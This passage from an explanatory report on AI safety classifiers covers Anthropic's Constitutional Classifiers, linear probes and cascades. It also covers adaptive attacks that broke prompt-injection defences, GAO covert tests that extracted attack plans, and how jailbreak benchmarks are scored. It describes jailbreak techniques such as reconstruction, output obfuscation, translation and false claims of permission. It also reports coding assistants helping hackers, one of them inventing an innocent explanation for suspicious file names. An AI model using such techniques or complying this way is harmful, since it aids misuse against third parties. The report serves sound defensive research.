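| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random examples | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Selected examples | 85.2% | 60.1% |

The improvement on Civil Comments is small but looks real, since the published figures imply that the false positive rate stayed at about 21%. On DynaHate, the implied false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%. About 55% of the DynaHate comments were toxic, so a filter that flagged every comment would have been nearly as accurate as the retrained one.

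Part of the gain in recall on DynaHate probably came from moving the threshold. After retraining, Xin and colleagues chose a new threshold using some of the new data, with a target recall of 85%. The classifier that wasn't retrained kept a threshold chosen on the old data. They set the thresholds for both retrained versions in the same way, so it is fairer to compare those two. In that comparison, selecting the examples raised recall by about 3.5 points.

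The method also depends on correct labels, which are missing in live use. Xin and colleagues used these labels both to count missed comments and to choose the retraining examples. They suggest that an operator could instead use delayed human reviews or disagreements between models, but they did not test this.

They also do not report how the retrained classifier performed on the older comments. Retraining may have weakened it on those comments, as fine-tuning apparently weakened Qwen3Guard. The operator should therefore keep its old test set and run the new version on it before replacing the old version.

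## Checking the model's output as it is written

Even a well-maintained input classifier lets some harmful requests through. If the model then starts to write a harmful answer, a classifier that reads the reply may still stop it. Checking the reply also helps with jailbreaks that look harmless until the model responds.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that filters typically check a reply only once it is complete. When an operator streams replies, users can therefore read harmful text before a filter detects it.

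A reply can also look harmless without its prompt. If a customer sends the billing assistant a numbered list of handsets and asks which one takes the best photos, the reply "Number three" breaks the billing-only rule.

### Judging an unfinished reply

A streaming classifier updates its score as the model writes and stops the reply if the score gets too high. The one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) performed about as well as classifiers that read whole replies, although it needed only the first 18% of the tokens on average.

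This may be less impressive than it sounds. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful reply in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a guard can score well by recognising harmful prompts without judging the replies. Such a guard would probably do worse on replies that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, which most need a streaming check. HaloGuard's developers therefore trained it with labels that mark where the harm begins in each unsafe reply.

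Such labels take work to produce. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids them by training a guard to forecast whether the likely continuations of a partial reply are harmful. This guard stopped more unsafe replies in time than a comparable guard that looked for the point where harm begins. But any guard that relies on forecasts can cut off a reply that would have stayed harmless.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

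Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of output filtering in a major product. Anthropic designed them to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and above all to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most requests in a domain. Someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

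Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained the first generation:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. It is separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. In Anthropic's own example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests of both kinds and answered them.
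3. Other programs translated and reworded these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. Without examples of ordinary chemistry questions, a classifier can easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

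The output classifier gives a score after every token, and the software stops the reply as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. During training, the classifier predicts from each partial reply whether the complete reply will be harmful. Later in training, the prediction at each point becomes the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to try to break a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

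The figures that people usually quote come from a later, more practical version, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on (given in the paper as "less than 5%"). The 86% is not a typical success rate, because the researchers had discarded attempts that failed even against a model without safety training.

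About 14% of a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming succeeded against the safety-trained model without classifiers. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many participants, to get past the filter, had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

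The practical version needed an estimated 23.7% more computing than the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

The 4.4% mostly reflects tests on complete replies, so it can miss cases where the classifier stopped a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this by cutting each blocked reply at the token where its score first crossed the threshold. In 117 of the 10,000 attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. During the red-teaming, a bug also made the software keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report of an apparent universal jailbreak depended on this bug.

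In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including automatic feedback on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in real use it could have responded to the attacks.

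### What two separate classifiers miss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses found in further testing. A reconstruction attack scatters the harmful request through otherwise harmless material, so that it becomes recognisable only when the model puts it together. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has read the prompt can understand it.

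Both attacks exploit the fact that the two classifiers check the prompt and the answer separately. The input classifier checks the prompt before the model has assembled the request, and the output classifier checks the answer without the explanation of what it means.

These attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Under two attacks that combined both methods, it scored 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may receive a wrong answer and be unable to tell. But the gap between the two scores worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests someone could find an attack that damages the answers less.

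### Reading the prompt and reply together

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, with the prompt as context. In the handset example, it would read both the list and "Number three". The classifier needed no special training for this, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

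The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to read the replies. To reduce this, the researchers added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, that reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. This cascade is much like the two-stage check on coding actions.

The cascade and other improvements cut computation by a factor of 5.4. An updated large classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade contributed less than half of the saving. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to read everything.

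### A probe in place of the small classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The protected model already computes internal vectors for every token in order to write its reply, and the probe reuses them. If ψₜ is a list of all those numbers at token t, the probe's raw score is

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here W is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned in training. The score is a logit, which converts into a probability of harm through

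σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2 means about 88% and −2 means about 12%. The researchers estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the probe averages them over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₍M−1₎) / M

In the main experiments, M was 16. If one token gets a score of 10 and the 15 before it get −4, the average is about −3.1, so the single token doesn't stop the reply. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

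### Training on replies that start harmlessly

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one go on to give dangerous instructions. If every token in that reply counts equally as harmful, the shared opening is labelled harmful in one reply and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at about 50%. It would then score many ordinary answers as suspicious.

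Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Let ℓₜ be the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, which is −log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The total penalty is

L = Σ wₜ ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The weights are calculated with a softmax, so they add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly they favour the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

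An invented exchange with only four scored positions shows the effect. Suppose the probe's scores are −4, −4, −4 and 3, so it sees nothing wrong until the end. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, and the total penalties are:

| Correct label for the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange was harmful, the probe's scores were correctly low until the evidence appeared and high afterwards. Equal weights would penalize the low early scores, while softmax weights hardly do. If the exchange was harmless, the high last score was a false alarm, and softmax weights penalize it about four times as heavily as equal weights would. This suits streaming, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of a legitimate answer.

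On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. Leaving out either the averaging or the softmax weights made it worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them had thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

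The probe and the large classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that internal vectors are harder to manipulate than a model's visible answers. These 7,000 exchanges can't show whether that is true, because the set was fixed, so nobody could revise an attack after the probe caught it. A probe also has to match the model whose vectors it reads, so representation drift after an update can make it less accurate.

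### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a large classifier. The score for those exchanges is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a pharmacology student asks about a toxic drug. The probe gives a score of 2, and the classifier, which reads the text, gives −3. The final score is

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25

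That corresponds to a probability of about 44%. If the system blocks anything above 0, the student gets her answer, although the probe alone would have blocked it. If the classifier had been less confident and given −1, the final score would have been 0.65, a probability of about 66%, and the system would have blocked the reply.

The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. If the probe gives a harmful exchange −3, which is too low to pass it on, the classifier never runs, even though it might have given the exchange 6, for a final score of 1.05 and a block. The threshold for passing exchanges on therefore has to be low. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the system flagged and refused 0.05%.

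### Did each system improve on the last?

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack all four systems, using eight forbidden questions in each attack. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the published counts, and shows computing use relative to the first system.

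| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Computing | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

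The saving in computing is large and clear. The improvement in robustness is much less certain, because the last rate depends on a single vulnerability. If rare events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When λ is the expected number, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ) and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ). The 95% interval for one observed event runs between the values of λ that satisfy

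1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.025

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both limits by 198 gives the interval per thousand attempts, which contains the rates of all three earlier systems. If the last system were no better than the first, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none. If it were no better than the exchange classifier, this would happen about 48% of the time.

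There is somewhat better evidence that reading prompts and replies together helps. The three systems that do this had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4.5% of the time.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. Cunningham and colleagues also counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their messages refused, so a classifier's strictness could affect how many attempts it is judged on.

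The tests differed in other ways too. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4 and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. If so, the later systems are better than they appear from their rates.

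No participant found an attack that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists, including for the last system.

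Anthropic describes the last system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38 percentage points from January 2025, which was not statistically significant. The rate is about 32% lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table and about 39% higher than that of the two-stage cascade. None of these figures is strictly a false positive rate, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

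### The classifiers now in use

Other large developers use similar designs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for GPT-5 starts with a fast classifier that passes only text about biology to a second classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak rather than for a topic. Google DeepMind also uses cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026.

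Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, their findings helped the company strengthen the system.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. Early data reported by SecurityWeek showed that at most 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts single requests and covers different subjects. Users did notice the blocks, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that caused a switch "sometimes comically" broad.

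Before Fable 5 launched, an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. Within weeks of the launch, a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This shows that Anthropic can close a known gap quickly, but not how well the classifier would block a technique that nobody has reported yet.

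Another researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. After examining the examples, the company said that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Evidence that a model has stopped refusing doesn't show that it can deliver a dangerous answer, because the classifiers may still block it.

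In September 2026, the system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's classifiers were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", the highest of five levels on its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. This does not rule out a jailbreak of "high" severity, though each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find.

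### After the reply

Anthropic also checks conversations after the model has answered. These checks can't prevent the reply from reaching the user, but they let the company use a slower or more thorough method and then investigate the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Claude itself gets a short instruction after each response to assess whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the text.

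At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. Self-assessment did find large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a tool that looks for misuse spread over many requests. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), the tool is meant for business customers who don't let Anthropic store their conversations, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

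All of these checks work only if the software runs them. Anthropic deliberately exempts some approved users from its weapons classifiers, but it has also left the classifiers off where it should not have. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) states that the biological-weapons classifiers were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this, because the fault was in which conversations they covered.

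## Filters against people who adapt to them

People usually try something else when a filter blocks them. Static tests don't account for this, because researchers run a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and count how many get through. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack against that particular defence until it works or the budget runs out.

Static tests tend to overstate robustness. Developers often build a defence using the same public attacks that later appear in the test, or similar ones, so a good score may only mean that the defence works against old attacks. A spam filter that catches only familiar spam is still useful because most spam is familiar, but an attacker looks for inputs the filter hasn't seen.

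A static test also doesn't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. A defence that blocks 990 of the 1,000 attacks in the test has an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten can keep using it.

Young's 145 prompts were new to the guard models, but the test was not adaptive because nobody rewrote the prompts after a guard blocked them.

### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences faced prompt injections and two faced jailbreaks. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence. Automated attacks succeeded at these rates:

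| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text reminds the model which instructions to follow | Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 96% to 98%, Spotlighting 99% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign 96%, Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100% |
| Detectors | A separate classifier looks for attacks | PIGuard 71%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PromptGuard 94% |
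| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't expected to know about | MELON 76% to 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the detectors come from tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, so small differences between rows don't show which defence is better.

Training on known attacks did not prepare models for new ones. MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a static test, but the rate here was 96% when attackers adapted to the defense. In image recognition, where researchers have studied this problem for longer, the training that gave real protection generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Guo and colleagues' training on conflicting instructions works in a similar way. It reduced successful attacks by people but didn't eliminate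 them.

The detectors failed partly because many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text.

### From zero to 75%

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, the test for tool-using assistants, which has only a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran one of those fixed attacks and their own adaptive search on 80 scenarios. The table gives the attacks' success rates against two models and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed under each defence.

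| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
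| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in three quarters of the scenarios. An operator that added a detector and ran only the fixed attack would measure a 0% success rate and might credit the detector.

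PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. PIGuard blocked so much legitimate work that some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking text in general. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their small advantage if operators tuned them to a practical false positive rate.

The model mattered at least as much as the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted more attacks than Gemini did with any defence except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting adds no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. However, the search varied a lot from run to run, and they expect a longer search would also break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios.

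These models are more than a year old and several of the detectors are small classifiers, so the results can't show how well the newest models or the larger classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI would do. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because a planted instruction can't change the plan in most of these scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task.

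### What the attackers were allowed

Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker. Their search for attacks could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and when a detector was in place, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. They wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. Computer security has long taken this approach, on the principle that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works.

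An attacker gets less help from an ordinary deployment. The phone company wouldn't show customers its detector's score, and it could suspend an account after a few dozen blocked messages. Someone who plants instructions in an email to a stranger may never find out how the stranger's assistant responded. The published rates are therefore probably higher than those an operator would see from a typical attacker.

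But the attacks often needed only a small part of the budget. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, half of the successful searches found a working attack within 13 queries. With PIGuard, the median rose from 13 to 46 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 58 to 82 for GPT-5 Mini. These figures leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort, but they suggest that the defences mostly slowed the search down.

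Hiding a defence's details had a limited effect too. The search broke MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description. Operators also can't keep a public detector's scores secret, because anyone can run a copy and see them.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know which defences were in use, but after each attempt they could see the assistant's reasoning and actions, which most real attackers couldn't do.

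The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because perhaps hundreds of them took part and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

An operator that tests only with automated tools will miss some weaknesses that people find. Any failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since the attacker may not have been good enough.

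### Four covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning violent attacks. The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that they succeeded on all four.

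The investigators' prompts triggered at least one safeguard on every platform, such as a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension. The investigators got around these safeguards each time with common techniques, and every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. They then checked with experts and through their own research that the information was sound.

Each platform had only one test. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result, so the tests can't show whether one company's safeguards are better than another's. Four tests are also too few to establish a success rate. If such an attempt worked only half the time, all four would still succeed in one of every 16 sets of tests, on average.

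But a determined person doesn't need a high success rate. The GAO's tests are good evidence that persistence could defeat the safeguards on widely used products, without the 800 automated queries or the detector scores that Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers. The tests provide less evidence about the classifiers Anthropic built to block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because the scenarios involved conventional attacks.

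It is harder to judge how much the platforms added to what an attacker could already do. According to the GAO's summary, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A filter that looks for secret or highly technical facts could miss this kind of help, because the harm comes from selecting and arranging public facts.

In response to the findings, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, told the GAO that they continually test their systems, expand their safeguards and use several layers of protection, according to ABC News. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The tests took place before those changes, so they can't confirm or refute this.

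### Hackers who simply claimed permission

Many real attackers seem to put much less effort into getting past safeguards than the GAO's investigators did. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) draws on records that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor left on hackers' computers. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

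Cisco Talos, the technology company Cisco's security research group, found that most of the time the hacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated disguises. Some hackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition, or as a search for flaws that a company would pay them to report. A few divided a project into pieces that looked harmless separately, much as in the conversations that Mishra and colleagues simulated.

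In one case, a model objected that a man's mass mailing was close to phishing, but dropped the objection when he claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his service. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere. Yong and Bach found the same behavior in reasoning models.

Some models did resist. One asked for written authorisation before it would test a company's systems. Another repeatedly objected to helping someone build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. One hacker gave up on persuading a model and switched to another without safeguards, which did the work.

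The records can't show how often refusals succeed. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused or accepted, and someone whom a model refused immediately would leave few records. Hackers who expose their own records may also be more careless than most hackers.

Even so, a better classifier that reads only the text still can't reliably tell a false claim of permission from a true one, because the two can be word for word the same. Security professionals truthfully make such claims every day. Cisco Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions listed exactly which of a company's systems the company had authorised him to test. The developer or operator has to check who the person is and what they are allowed to do, or else accept that the filter will sometimes help a criminal or turn away a professional.

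### Why success rates from different studies rarely match

Published attack results can't be used to rank PIGuard against Anthropic's latest classifiers, because they were measured differently. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios, while red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's classifiers. The first figure is a share of scenarios, each with up to 800 queries, and the second is a share of individual attempts. An attack on Anthropic's system also had to get detailed answers to most of eight questions to count.

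Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter. The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

To see why, take p = 0.01. One attempt fails 99% of the time, so 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one success:

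| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 800 | 99.97% |

One study could therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same model.

Attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests always work and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but repeating the same request 100 times gains nothing. An adaptive attacker, on the other hand, can do better than independent attempts would, because each failure helps to improve the next attempt. Converting a single-attempt rate into a 100-attempt rate therefore requires data on how success varies between requests and over time.

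Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an old model from Meta. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as harmful. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and the same ordinary randomness setting. Another language model judged at least one of the 100 answers harmful for half of the requests.

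The result also depends on who judges the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second method is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. In the third, a language model rates whether the answer is specific and convincing. The average success rates over the three models included these:

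| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by two of the methods and the least successful by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request back into English without refusing it or helping with it.

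The language model counted far more successes for persuasion and fiction than the trained classifier did, so it wasn't stricter across the board. These results show that changing the judge can reverse the ranking of attacks, but determining which judge was right would require human labels for each answer.

In the bottom row, 8% of the requests succeeded with no attack, by the language model's verdicts. All of those successes came from Vicuna, which answered 24% of the plain requests. Reporting a 30% success rate against such a model without this baseline overstates the attack's effect, because some of the failures would have happened anyway.

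Errors by the judge also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model always refuses, but the judge mistakes 1% of its refusals for harmful answers. If those mistakes are independent, the judge will wrongly report success on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. In the repeated test of Llama 2, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, though some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the question.

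Automated attackers can exploit a faulty judge without anyone intending it. In an early version of one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to get a high score with endless repetition, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked their final successes by hand.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse depending on how much effort each is allowed. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, repeated rewording could generate up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario got one, and rewording led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both methods to five answers, rewording trailed by 50 points. They also ran fewer separate searches for rewording, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

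Success rates can mislead even when they come from the same contest. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. This doesn't mean that the defence helped the attackers, because the contest rewarded the shortest successful text. People who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions, each of which could count as another success.

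Nguyen and colleagues recommend that studies define success explicitly, give competing attacks equal numbers of answers, check the judge's accuracy and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. The last would be especially useful to an operator. If the phone company suspends an account after 20 blocked messages, it needs to know how many attacks succeed within 20 attempts, which it can't learn from a single-attempt rate or a rate after 800 queries.

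## What combining filters adds, what it costs and what it cannot do

An operator that doesn't trust any single filter can add a second one. Suppose the phone company blocks a message if either of two filters flags it. Each filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The combined result depends on whether the two make their mistakes on the same messages:

| Relation between the filters' errors | Harmful messages passed | Legitimate messages blocked |
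|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 0% | 2% |
| They are independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| They have a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| They coincide completely | 10% | 1% |

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones, and a message passes only if neither filter flags it. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful messages pass, and so do 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of legitimate ones. If both filters miss exactly the same harmful messages, adding the second doesn't catch any more of them.

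For anything in between, let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. Then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each have a 10% miss rate and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same harmful input is 1%. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.09), which raises that chance to 5.5%.

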